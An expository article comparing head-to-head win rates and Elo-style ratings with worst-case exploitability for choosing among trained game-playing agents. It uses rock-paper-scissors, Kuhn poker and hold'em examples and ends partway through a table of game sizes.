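# Head-to-head win rates and worst-case exploitability as criteria for choosing between trained game-playing agents

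## Two ways to compare trained game-playing agents

A game-playing agent is a program that plays a game such as chess, Go or poker against an opponent. Most strong agents today are neural networks that learned by playing. Training usually produces several versions, because developers save copies of a network as it improves and rerun the training with different settings. They then have to choose one to release or enter in a competition. They can play the versions against each other and choose the one with the best results, or they can measure how much each version loses to an opponent whose only purpose is to beat it and choose the one that loses least. These two criteria, head-to-head results and worst-case exploitability, can lead to different choices.

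The public training run of KataGo, an open-source Go program, has used volunteers' computers since November 2020 and had produced 958 networks by late 2026. The project's website labels one of them the strongest based on Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses in about 2.1 million games between KataGo networks. The developers warn that using only KataGo networks may inflate the ratings a little, and they mix the pairings so that a few lopsided matchups do not distort the order. Even so, *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an attacker that won all 1,000 of its games against what was then the latest network with a confident rating, when that network played without look-ahead search.

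Researchers have long known both options. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) called tournaments by far the more common choice in AI. They pointed out that a tournament always produces a winner, but the win can be hard to interpret when results are noisy or when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Their alternative was to compute the worst case directly, which requires some game theory.

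### Games, strategies and training

The worst case has an exact definition in two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses. Chess, Go and two-player poker are examples. Chess and Go are also games of perfect information, because both players see everything that has happened so far. In games of imperfect information, something is hidden, such as the opponent's cards in poker.

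Games with simultaneous moves belong with poker here. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) use rock-paper-scissors to explain why in *OpenSpiel*, the guide to a software library of games and learning algorithms. Suppose the first player writes a move on a piece of paper and lays it face down, and then the second player does the same. The players now take turns, but the second still has to choose without knowing the first player's move, as in the ordinary game.

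A strategy, usually called a policy in machine learning, is a complete rule for playing a game. It gives the probability of each available action in every situation the player can tell apart from others. A poker strategy can therefore depend on the player's own cards and the betting, but not on the opponent's hidden cards. Probabilities are essential in games like rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always makes the same move loses every time to an opponent who knows it. A trained agent is a fixed strategy for each player position.

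Many agents learn through self-play. The program plays against itself or against earlier copies, and a learning algorithm shifts the network's probabilities toward actions that led to better scores. This needs no human opponents, but it also means that the agent practises only against play that resembles its own. With imperfect information the process can run in circles: a network that leans toward rock teaches itself paper, then scissors, then rock again. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, note that naive self-play can end in a policy that loses as much as the rules allow against the right opponent. (They also found that well-tuned versions of quite ordinary learning algorithms avoid this fate.)

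### From expected score to exploitability

One game is weak evidence of how two agents compare, since luck and the agents' own random choices affect the result. A more useful measure is the expected score, the average over infinitely many games. If the player in seat 1 uses strategy π₁ and the player in seat 2 uses π₂, the expected score for seat 1 is u₁(π₁, π₂), and the expected score for seat 2 is u₂(π₁, π₂) = −u₁(π₁, π₂).

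A best response to a fixed strategy is the strategy with the highest expected score against it. Finding one requires knowing the opponent's strategy, including all its probabilities, but not the opponent's cards or, in advance, the outcomes of its random choices.

Now suppose that the player in seat 1 has to announce a strategy and the player in seat 2 then picks a best response to it. A sensible first player announces the strategy whose worst case is least bad. One might expect that making the second player announce first would change the outcome. It doesn't, and this is the minimax theorem, which Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, give in this form:

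v = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of u₁(π₁, π₂)

The value of the game is v for seat 1 and −v for seat 2. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets, on average, at least the value of the game for their seat against any opponent.

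The value of a game need not be zero, because one seat may be better than the other. Rudolph and colleagues calculated the value for several games in which players cannot see each other's moves. In such a version of tic-tac-toe, moving first is worth about 0.67 points a game, where a win counts as 1. In a similar version of the board game Hex, on a 3-by-3 board, the value is 1, so a perfect first player always wins. An agent that loses that game in the second seat may have made no mistake. Seat advantage can also distort head-to-head results, so *NashPG* (2025), for example, assigns seats at random and reports average payoffs over 1,024 games next to its exploitability figures.

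Exploitability takes the seats into account by measuring the shortfall from the value. In seat 1 an agent should get v, and a best response holds it to some smaller amount. In seat 2 it should get −v, and again a best response holds it to less. When one averages the two shortfalls, v and −v cancel, and only the winnings of the best responses remain:

exploitability(π) = ½ × [ max over π₁′ of u₁(π₁′, π₂) + max over π₂′ of u₂(π₁, π₂′) ]

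Here π = (π₁, π₂) is the agent being evaluated, with one strategy for each seat, and π₁′ and π₂′ range over every strategy an opponent could play. Exploitability is the average amount a best response wins per game when it plays half of its games in each seat. Conveniently, v cancels, since nobody knows its value in large games. An agent with zero exploitability may still lose single games, or even every game from a bad seat, but no opponent can beat it on average across both seats.

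Readers who compare exploitability figures across papers should check which formula each paper uses, because some leave out the ½ and report the sum over the two seats. This sum is usually called NashConv, and the OpenSpiel guide distinguishes it from exploitability. However, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) note in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that the sum is called exploitability when there are two players, and *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) defines exploitability that way. The same agent therefore has twice the exploitability in a paper that reports the sum as in one that reports the average. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a reproduction of earlier results, uses the average throughout for this reason.

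### An example in rock-paper-scissors

A developer has two agents that play rock-paper-scissors, where a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Agent A plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Agent B always plays paper.

When they meet, B wins whenever A plays rock, which is half the time. B loses to scissors a quarter of the time and ties the remaining quarter. B's expected score is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game.

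To find the worst case, we check every reply to each agent. Against A, an opponent who always plays rock earns 0, one who always plays paper earns 0.25, and one who always plays scissors earns −0.25. No mix of these replies earns more than the best one, so the best response is paper and A's exploitability is 0.25. Against B, an opponent who always plays scissors wins every game, so B's exploitability is 1. The two seats are identical here, so averaging over them doesn't change either value.

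| Agent | Score against A | Score against B | Exploitability | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors) | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B (always paper) | +0.25 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Uniform (one third each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who chooses by head-to-head win rate keeps B, while one who chooses by worst-case exploitability keeps A. B happens to be the best response to A, so A has already faced its worst possible opponent in their match. B has not yet faced its worst opponent, a player who always chooses scissors.

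The uniform player in the last row has the best possible worst case but is a poor competitor. It wins a third of its games and loses a third against every opponent, including one that always plays rock. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) used matches of 1,000 rounds and a pool of 43 programs from two old programming competitions, many of which look for patterns in the opponent's past moves. The uniform player averaged 0 points a match, while a program called Greenberg averaged 288. The pool member that did best against Greenberg won fewer than 4 points a match, though a purpose-built attacker might win more. A player that always chose rock lost about 610 points a match on average and all 1,000 to its worst opponent. They concluded that neither average results nor robustness is generally enough alone.

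Rock-paper-scissors exaggerates the weakness of equilibrium play, though. It has no inherently bad moves, whereas in a larger game an opponent can blunder and lose points even to a player who isn't trying to exploit them. Rudolph and colleagues say that in complex games, an agent with low but nonzero exploitability still tends to win reliably in practice. But when Johanson and colleagues computed the worst case for more than three dozen poker strategies, they found that a better worst case did not always bring better tournament results.

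### Which opponents will the agent meet?

The conflict in the table also appears among trained networks. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, compared five training methods on a small version of Battleship, with ten training runs for each. One method won between 57% and 68% of its games against every rival. Holeček and Lisý then trained attackers against the finished agents. Averaged over the seats, the attackers won at least 0.58 per game against that method's agents, the second-worst result of the five, though nearly level with two others. The agents that were hardest to exploit lost 0.41 per game to their attackers, and they had lost 61.5% of their games to the method with the best win rates. (The paper reports sums, so these figures are half of the printed ones.) A trained attacker can miss the best response, so the true worst cases may be larger and the order might change. Even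 so, these results are hard to read as a single ranking by strength.

An agent with a bad worst case can still beat strong players. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), a study of competitive Pokémon battles, an attacker learned to win about 100% of its games against each of the four top-rated agents. The project's best agent still won matches against a human expert who had qualified for the world championships. Strong human players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row, so its results depended partly on how long each opponent had to study it.

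Exploitability measures the size of an agent's worst loss. As Davis and colleagues argue, it doesn't measure how easily an opponent can find the strategy that inflicts that loss. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two chess agents, a strong one that loses to one particularly clever line of play and another that always resigns. Both have the same, maximal exploitability, but the first is clearly the better choice for a tournament. Head-to-head results would immediately show the difference. But Timbers and colleagues add that these results give only a relative ranking, and the order can change with the set of agents that take part.

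The choice between agents A and B can depend on the mix of opponents they will face, which neither head-to-head win rate nor exploitability measures. Suppose a share q of the opponents always play scissors and the rest play like A. B's expected score is then 0.25 × (1 − q) − q points a game, and A's is 0.25 × q, so B is the better choice when q is below one sixth. At 10% scissors players, B averages 0.125 points a game and A averages 0.025. At 30%, B loses an average of 0.125 points a game and A wins 0.075.

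A developer seldom knows the future opponents this well, and some of them may change their play after studying the agent. The choice between the two criteria therefore depends on which one, measured before release, better predicts the chosen agent's results against the opponents it will actually meet.

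## What a win rate between agents measures

Head-to-head results are easy to collect, and you can rank agents by them without game theory. But the ranking depends on which agents took part, and it doesn't show how they would do against other opponents.

### From game results to a ranking

The results go into a table with a row and a column for each agent. The entry p(i, j) is agent i's win rate against agent j, where a draw counts as half a win. If a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1, a win rate of p gives an expected score of 2p − 1 per game, so a 60% win rate gives 0.2 points per game.

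Each agent in a pair has to play half of their games from each seat, because the seat can matter more than the agent. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents for the two-player card game Exploding Kittens. The player who moved first won 63.4% of the 612,500 games between them.

That study used the usual procedure on a large scale. Ten training runs, two for each of five recipes, saved checkpoints (copies of the network) along the way. For each recipe, 20 checkpoints played a round robin, in which every agent meets every other, with 300 games per pair. The best ten from each recipe then played a 50-agent round robin with 500 games per pair, and the top 20 from that stage played a final round robin with 2,000 games per pair. The three stages took nearly 1.28 million games.

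The simplest summary of such a table is the average of each row, which is the agent's average win rate over the pool. Most developers report Elo ratings instead, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Each agent i gets a single number r(i), and the ratings imply a win probability for every pair:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i)) / 400))

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between the two agents' ratings. It is 50% for equal ratings, 64% for a 100-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. Conversely, a win rate p corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), so an agent that wins 55% of its games is about 35 points stronger than its opponent.

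In the original Elo system, each game moves a player's rating by 16 or 32 times the difference between the actual and expected results. With a multiplier of 32, beating an equal opponent earns 16 points, while beating one rated 400 points lower earns about 3. Developers who already have all their results usually skip these updates and compute the ratings that make those results most likely. This is the Bradley–Terry method, though people still call the resulting ratings Elo.

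Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proved that Elo ratings settle exactly when each agent's expected total of wins matches its actual total. So in a full round robin, with the same number of games for every pair, Elo ranks agents in the same order as their average win rates. *Deviation Ratings* (2025), a paper on an alternative method, points out that Elo has an advantage when the table of results is incomplete. KataGo's 958 networks form about 458,000 pairs, so the project's 2.1 million rating games average fewer than five per pair. Plain win-rate averages would then overrate networks that had met weak opponents, whereas Elo corrects for opponent strength.

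### How many games a comparison needs

A win rate p measured over n independent games is an estimate with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). Near 50%, a margin of one percentage point requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01², or about 9,600 games. Halving the margin takes four times as many games.

| Games between two agents | 95% margin near 50% | In Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±69 |
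| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±31 |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | ±15 |
| 9,600 | ±1.0 point | ±7 |

An agent with a true win rate of 55% needs about 780 games for a four-in-five chance that the 95% confidence interval excludes 50%. Evaluations against people rarely include that many games. In *PokaiTrainer* (2026), a study of competitive Pokémon battles, two versions of an agent together won 89 of 150 best-of-three sets on a public ladder. Their win rate was 59%, with a 95% interval of 51% to 67%, equivalent to an advantage of 7 to 123 Elo points.

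Choosing the top agent makes the problem worse, since the agent with the highest score was often lucky. Suppose 20 equally strong agents each play 400 games against the same equally strong opponent. The best of them will, on average, show a win rate of nearly 55%, which overstates its strength by 33 Elo points. One of the two Pokémon accounts climbed to a rating of 1492 and soon fell back. Both kept returning to between 1350 and 1400, and *PokaiTrainer* reports that range as the agent's strength. The simple fix is to have the finalists play fresh games, as in Ananda Kumar's last round robin.

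A win rate averaged over a pool of opponents is more precise than one from a single pairing. If an agent plays 500 games against each of 49 opponents, its average is based on 24,500 games and has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. With that many games, sampling error is no longer the main concern.

### Cycles and copies

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Every agent averages 50%, so all three get the same Elo rating, which implies a 50% win rate in every match. All three implied win rates are wrong by 20 points, however many games the agents play. Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo can reproduce a table of win rates if and only if the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), add up to zero around every trio, where p is the probability that each agent beats the next. Here each term is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, and the three add up to 2.54.

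It is at least defensible to call three agents, A, B and C, tied if they beat each other in a circle. But suppose an exact copy of C joins them and wins half its games against the original.

| Agent | Average without the copy | Average with the copy | Elo with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 43.3% | −35 |
| B | 50% | 56.7% | +35 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Copy of C | – | 50% | 0 |

B comes first because the pool now contains two copies of C, the opponent it beats most often, although no agent has become better or worse at the game. The new ratings imply that B beats A 60% of the time, but B actually wins 30%. With ten copies of C instead of two, B's average win rate would rise to 66%.

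Cycles like this occur among real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at published results for seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and for Zen, an older rival. One AlphaGo version relied on a network that estimates who is winning, and another on a network that proposes moves. The first version beat the second 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. When Elo ratings were fitted to all eight programs, the side that lost more often had the higher rating in two of these three matchups.

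Near-copies are common because checkpoints from the same training run differ little from each other. Nine of the 20 agents in Ananda Kumar's final round robin came from a single run, so an agent that happens to do well against that run gets credit for it nine times.

The same study shows how much a ranking can depend on the pool. One agent, which Ananda Kumar describes as a specialist, won 58.5% of its games in the 50-agent round robin and came first. A "generalist" trained with another recipe came second with 57.0%. When only the top 20 played again, the generalist won 54.5% and the specialist 53.9%. That gap is small enough to be luck, but the change between the two round robins is not. In the first, the specialist had won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest, so without the weaker agents it lost a good share of its wins. In the second, the generalist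 beat all 19 of its opponents, while the specialist beat only 8.

Among the top 20 agents of the larger round robin, the lower-rated agent won by more than the margin of error in 26 of the 190 pairs. If all the pairs had been evenly matched, chance would have produced about five such results. In 15% of all possible trios, the agents formed a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. That figure alone proves little, since coin flips would produce 25% and some of these matches were close.

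This matters less often in practice than the theory might suggest, at least for ranking a broad field. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared ranking methods on simulated data and Atari game scores, and found Elo consistently reliable at reducing ranking errors with few samples. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) rated 24 chess engines in two ways, by a round robin among themselves and by games against outside engines of known strength. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84, or 0.94 among the 12 engines strong enough for the outside opponents to measure properly, although most pairs in the round robin had played only two games.

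A field like that contains very strong and very weak players, which almost any sensible method can tell apart. Choosing between the best few checkpoints is harder, because their average results are close and particular matchups can decide their order.

### Repairs: Nash averaging and α-Rank

Balduzzi and colleagues extended the Elo formula to represent cycles by giving each agent two more numbers, and the fitted model then favoured the right side in all three Go matchups. However, it had 24 numbers to fit 28 pairings, so a closer fit is to be expected. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that plain Elo predicts well when each pair has played few games, even where its assumptions fail. The richer model did much worse when players' strengths changed over time and the matchmaking was uneven.

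Balduzzi and colleagues' other proposal, Nash averaging, changes how much each opponent counts. It treats the table of results as a new game in which two players each choose an agent from the pool, possibly at random, and the chosen agents play for them. The payoff is the logarithm of the odds of winning. This game has a Nash equilibrium, a mix of agents that no other mix from the pool beats on average. If there are several, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Each agent's rating is its average payoff against that mix.

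In the cycle of A, B and C, the equilibrium puts a third of the weight on each agent, and all three get a rating of zero. When a copy of C is added, A and B keep their thirds, C and its copy get a sixth each, and all the ratings stay at zero. Weak agents usually get no weight, so beating them by a large margin doesn't raise an agent's rating. If one agent beats every other, as Ananda Kumar's generalist did in the final round robin, it gets all the weight.

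Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of protection in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using a comparison of language models in which prompts take the place of opponents. They added as many as 1,000 near-copies of prompts on which one model did badly. The Elo ratings became more and more skewed, while ratings based on an equilibrium changed only gradually.

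Nash averaging can also show which agents are worth keeping as test opponents. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a study of simulated soccer, Nash averaging gave weight to only three of ten trained teams. Those three teams' results against each other did not fit any ranking, a pattern the researchers say other evaluation methods would have hidden.

Nash averaging is less helpful to a developer who has to pick one agent. Every agent with weight in the equilibrium gets the same rating, so the method often produces a tie. Small changes in the results can also change the weights sharply. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' three-agent examples, a tiny change takes an agent from half of the weight to none, which is a problem when the results have a sampling error of a few points. They add that the method is only as good as its data.

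Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, borrowed a model from evolutionary biology instead. Imagine a population in which everyone uses the same agent. Now and then one individual switches to a different agent, chosen at random. The newcomer either takes over the whole population or dies out, and its chance of taking over depends on how the two agents do against each other:

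chance of taking over = (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−αmd))

Here d is the newcomer's advantage in payoff, m is the size of the population, and α sets how strongly success spreads. If the two agents are equal, the newcomer's chance of taking over is 1/m. The process repeats forever, and α-Rank orders the agents by the share of time that the population spends with each. In rock-paper-scissors, each gets a third of the time. The calculation stays manageable for games with many players, where finding a Nash equilibrium can be intractable.

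α-Rank handles cycles, but it does not remove the effect of copies. Take the four agents from the table above, with a very large α, so that the better agent always takes over. A population that uses A now has two possible newcomers that can displace it, C and its copy, while a population that uses B has only one. Working through the steps, the population spends 40% of its time with B and 20% with each of the others. B is first again.

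### Opponents outside the pool

All these methods start from the same table, so they share its main limit. Let π = (π₁, π₂) be the agent under evaluation and σ = (σ₁, σ₂) any member of the pool, each with one strategy per seat. Averaged over the seats, σ wins this much against π:

½ × [ u₁(σ₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, σ₂) ]

Exploitability has the same form, except that the best possible strategy for each seat replaces σ₁ and σ₂. This means σ can't win more against π than the exploitability of π. The same limit applies to every member of the pool, and so to any weighted average of their winnings.

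A pool therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability. A heavy loss to any member proves that an agent has a serious weakness, but an agent with no such losses may still lose heavily to an opponent outside the pool. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, one agent favours rock and the other always plays paper. In a pool of just these two, Nash averaging would put all its weight on the paper player, even though it loses every game to an opponent that always plays scissors.

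The bound is also least informative for the agents that a developer is most likely to choose. The specialist won 37% of its games against its hardest opponent, so its exploitability is at least about 0.26 points a game, give or take sampling error. The generalist won at least 49% against each opponent it played, so its bound is about 0.02, which is close to zero. Its true exploitability could still be higher than the specialist's.

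How far the bound falls short depends on the pool. In their rock-paper-scissors study, Lanctot and colleagues recorded each of the 43 programs' worst average loss to another member. The mean of these losses was 316 points per 1,000-round match. They then trained eight attackers against each program, using two learning algorithms and different lengths of memory, and kept the best result, which averaged 420 points. For a typical program, the worst loss within the pool was about three quarters of the loss to the best attacker, and for most programs it was between half and all of that loss. The pool did fairly well, but many different programmers had written its entries, and the organisers had added deliberately weak ones with odd habits. Few developers have such a varied pool. The attackers' winnings are also only a lower bound on exploitability.

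Adding a strong opponent doesn't necessarily close the gap between head-to-head results and exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, and played it against a strategy close to a Nash equilibrium. The agent lost 0.72 points a game. Its exploitability was 2.39, more than three times as much and slightly worse than that of a player who acts at random. Like the uniform player in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit its opponent's weaknesses.

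A pool member's measured winnings against an agent can exceed that agent's exploitability, even though its true winnings can't, because the largest of many noisy results is probably too high. Lanctot and colleagues measured a worst loss of about 9 points a match for the uniform random player, whose exploitability is zero. They attributed this to noise and to the computer's random numbers, which follow a fixed sequence.

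The evidence is weaker still when developers use the pool's results to improve their agents. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) rated programs against a frozen pool from a long-running game competition, and the programs' designers received those ratings as feedback during development. The paper therefore says that its results do not measure performance against unseen opponents. Fixing every weakness that opponents in the pool can exploit improves the bound but may leave other weaknesses in place.

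### Why checkpoints from one run miss each other's weaknesses

A pool of checkpoints from a single self-play run is particularly poor at exposing weaknesses. Each checkpoint is produced by training an earlier one further, so it inherits the earlier one's mistakes unless later games corrected them. Those games come from the same run, so if its agents rarely enter a certain kind of position, the network gets almost no training on it and has to extrapolate from positions that may have little in common with it.

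To expose such a weakness, an opponent has to steer the game into the unfamiliar position and then play it better than the agent does. Another checkpoint from the same run is unlikely to do either, because it has learned to play much the same moves. It seldom reaches the position, and when it does, it probably misevaluates it in the same way. If both checkpoints evaluate a losing position as winning, one may steer into it and win because the other fails to find the refutation. The result then appears to confirm the wrong evaluation, and the mistake can remain undiscovered after thousands of games between them.

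In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent trained by self-play may overfit to its own policy. To counter this, their training method rewards some randomness in the agent's moves. They also tested their board-game agents against networks that other researchers had trained. On a 9-by-9 Go board, their agent won 89% of its games against the outside network, while two agents from rival methods won 37% and 7%.

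Testing against an outside opponent avoids the problem of shared training, but using only one such opponent brings back the problem of cycles. If the two AlphaGo versions above had been judged only by their games against Zen, the version that proposes moves would have scored 100% and the other 40%, even though the latter wins 70% of their direct games.

Two of Ananda Kumar's recipes, which differed in one setting, come closest to a direct test of what practice against copies does. In the first, the agent trained against a growing collection of its own snapshots and 30 fixed opponents, such as a hand-written program. The second reserved at least 40% of the opponent choices for the fixed opponents. Two language models, given the same information as the agents, then played against the best checkpoints from both recipes. They won 14.8% of their games against agents from the first recipe and 7.3%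 against agents from the second. But agents from the second recipe did worse than those from the first when playing other trained agents. The second recipe's three finalists ranked 16th, 17th and 20th out of 20 by number of opponents beaten.

Across all 20 finalists, rank in the pool had little relation to results against the language models. The correlation was −0.12 for rank by opponents beaten and −0.28 for rank by Elo, and with only 20 agents neither differs clearly from zero. Ananda Kumar suggests that agents trained mostly against their own snapshots learn to beat strong players similar to themselves, while training against fixed opponents prepares agents for unfamiliar play.

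That explanation fits the comparison between the two recipes, but not all the other results. Agents from another recipe, which by the end of training played their own snapshots in about 97% of games, did better against the language models than agents from the first recipe did. Each recipe was also run from only one random starting point. Because the language models were weak players, games against them could show that the pool ranking did not carry over to outside opponents, but could reveal little about how badly any of these agents could lose.

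## Computing how much a perfect opponent would win

Testing an agent against a pool of opponents gives only a lower bound on its exploitability. The exact figure requires a best response, which a computer can find in a small enough game without playing any matches. Once the agent's strategy is fixed, its actions can be treated as another source of chance, like the shuffling of cards. Only the opponent still has decisions to make, and a program can find the best ones by working backward from the end of the game.

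### A walk over the game tree

A game tree has a branch for every possible deal and action, and each path through it is one way the game can go. The responder is the opponent looking for a best response to the agent. The responder knows the agent's strategy but can't see the agent's cards, so some points in the tree look identical to the responder. Points that look identical form an information set, and the responder has to act the same way at all of them.

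The standard algorithm, as Johanson and colleagues describe it, visits the whole tree once:

1. On the way down, it carries a list with one probability for each hand the agent might hold. This is the chance that the agent was dealt that hand and then acted as it has so far.
2. At the end of a game, it multiplies the responder's payoff against each of those hands by the hand's probability and adds up the results.
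3. On the way back up, it adds the values of the branches wherever chance or the agent acts. Where the responder acts, it keeps only the action with the highest value for the information set as a whole.

The value at the top of the game tree is what a best response wins per game from that seat. A second walk through the tree gives the value for the other seat, and exploitability is the average of the two.

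### A worked example with three cards

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduces poker to three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each player puts in one unit and gets one card. The player in seat 1 passes or bets one more unit, and then the player in seat 2 has the same choice. If both pass, the higher card wins one unit, and if both bet, it wins two. A player who passes after the other bets folds and loses one unit. If seat 1 passes and seat 2 bets, seat 1 gets another turn to call (match the bet) or fold. With six deals and five betting sequences, there are 30 possible games.

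Suppose an agent follows the same rule in both seats. With a 3, it bets whenever it can and calls every bet. With a 2, it never bets but calls half the bets it faces. With a 1, it bluffs half the time and never calls.

This agent plays in seat 1. Each deal has a probability of 1/6, or two twelfths. When the agent holds a 1, it bets half of the time, so each action has a probability of one twelfth per deal. The responder has six information sets, and all probabilities and values below are in twelfths.

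| Responder's card | Agent's action | Agent's possible cards (probability) | Value of passing or folding | Value of betting or calling | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pass | 1 (1), 2 (2) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Bet | 1 (1) | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Pass | 1 (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Bet | 1 (1), 3 (2) | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | Pass | 2 (2) | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | Bet | 3 (2) | −2 | −4 | −2 |

In the fourth row, the responder holds a 2 and faces a bet. Folding loses one unit whatever the agent holds, for a value of −3. Calling wins two units from the 1 and loses two to the 3, for a value of 2 − 4 = −2, so the responder calls. In the fifth row, the responder holds a 1 and the agent has passed, so the agent must have a 2. A bluff wins one unit half of the time and loses two otherwise. It therefore loses half a unit on average, while passing always loses one unit, so the responder bluffs.

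The last column adds up to 2, so a best response wins 2/12, or about 0.167 units a game. Kuhn calculated that seat 2 wins only 1/18, or about 0.056, when both players play perfectly. In his solution, a player in seat 1 who always bets a 3 should bluff with a third of the 1s and call with two thirds of the 2s. The agent bluffs more often than this and calls less often, so the responder gains by calling with a 2 and bluffing with a 1.

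The responder must make one choice per information set because it can't see the agent's card. If it could, it would call against the 1 in the fourth row and fold against the 3, which would raise that row's value from −2 to 0 and double the total to 4/12. The extra winnings would come from seeing a card that should be hidden. Timbers and colleagues kept their search for best responses from using the true hidden cards for the same reason.

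In the other seat, the responder acts first and may have two decisions to make. The walk evaluates the later one first. If a responder holding a 2 passes and the agent then bets, calling is worth −2 and folding −3, as before, so the responder would call. The agent may also pass with a 1, which is worth +1 to the responder, so passing at the start is worth −1 in total. Betting at the start wins one unit when the agent folds a 1 and loses two when the agent holds a 3, for a value of −2, so the responder passes.

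The best values from this seat add up to 0 over all three cards. The agent's exploitability is therefore ½ × (1/6 + 0) = 1/12, or about 0.083 units per game.

### From three cards to Texas hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages. Players bet before any shared cards appear and again after each stage. In the limit version, the bet sizes are fixed. The two-player limit game has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, so a computer that processed three billion states per second would take almost ten years to visit them all. In 2011, Johanson and colleagues cut the computation to 76 days on one processor by making four changes that don't affect its result.

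The first and most important change was to walk over a tree of public states. A public state consists of the betting and the shared cards, which is all that a spectator who sees no private cards would know. At each public state, the responder could hold up to 1,326 different hands. The agent can't see which one, so it plays each of its own hands the same way against all of them. The walk can therefore look up the agent's probabilities once and use them for all of the responder's hands. It returns a list with one value per hand instead of a single value, and takes the maximum separately for each hand. In the three-card game, this means looking up once how the agent plays each card and filling in the "Pass" rows together, then the "Bet" rows. Johanson and colleagues estimate that the change made the calculation about 110 times faster.

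The second change sped up the sums at the end of the game. With all five shared cards on the table, each player can hold any of 1,081 hands, and comparing every hand with every other takes over a million steps. But only the order of the hands matters, so the program can sort them by strength and move up the list, keeping running totals of the probability of weaker and stronger hands. Because two players can't hold the same card, the program subtracts the opponent's hands that contain either of the responder's cards, then adds back the one hand that contains both, which it has subtracted twice. The change made the evaluation 7.7 times faster.

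Third, many deals differ only in the names of the suits. Treating them as one deal, with the appropriate weight, makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the agent plays all such deals identically, which a neural network does not do automatically.

Finally, separate parts of the tree don't depend on each other, so they can be solved in parallel. The first betting round can lead to a second in seven ways, and there are then 1,755 distinct sets of three shared cards, which makes 12,285 separate problems per seat. Each problem took about four and a half minutes, and with 72 processors the whole calculation finished in just over a day.

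Johanson (2016) points out in a doctoral thesis on poker programs that measuring a strategy's worst case is still far easier than finding an unbeatable strategy. Solving limit hold'em to a very close approximation took 900 processor-years, over 4,000 times as much as computing one best response, with an algorithm that used the same walk over public states.

Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.

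| Agent in two-player limit hold'em | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Always folds | 750 |
| Always calls | 1,163 |
| Calls or raises with equal probability | 2,407 |
| Always raises | 3,698 |
| Chooses actions at random | 4,400 |

The first four values come from Johanson and colleagues. The last is half the figure that Timbers and colleagues report, because they add the two seats together. The value for always folding can be calculated by hand, because the agent loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other. For the agent that always raises, a member of an online poker forum had already worked out the same answer in 2007.

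An agent with an exploitability above 750 mbb/g would do better in the worst case by folding every hand. For comparison, Johanson and colleagues cite a rule of thumb among professionals that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g.

### Which games allow an exact score

The same method works for a trained neural network if the game is small enough to run the network at every information set. Holeček and Lisý did this for the agents in their comparison by storing the network's action probabilities in a table and computing the best response from it. The result is exact except for rounding in the network's output.

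Scoring an agent that looks ahead before each move takes much more computation, because each table entry requires a full search. At one second per search, filling in the table for a game with six million information sets would take 69 days on a single machine.

Until recently, researchers who trained such networks mostly computed exact scores in tiny games. Leduc poker, the most common choice, has 936 information sets, and a computer can find a best response in about 30 microseconds. Rudolph and colleagues list earlier papers in which the largest game with exact scores has 24,576 information sets. They released a free program, exp-a-spiel, that computes exact scores for five much larger games.

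| Game | States | Information sets | Time for a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 11 seconds |
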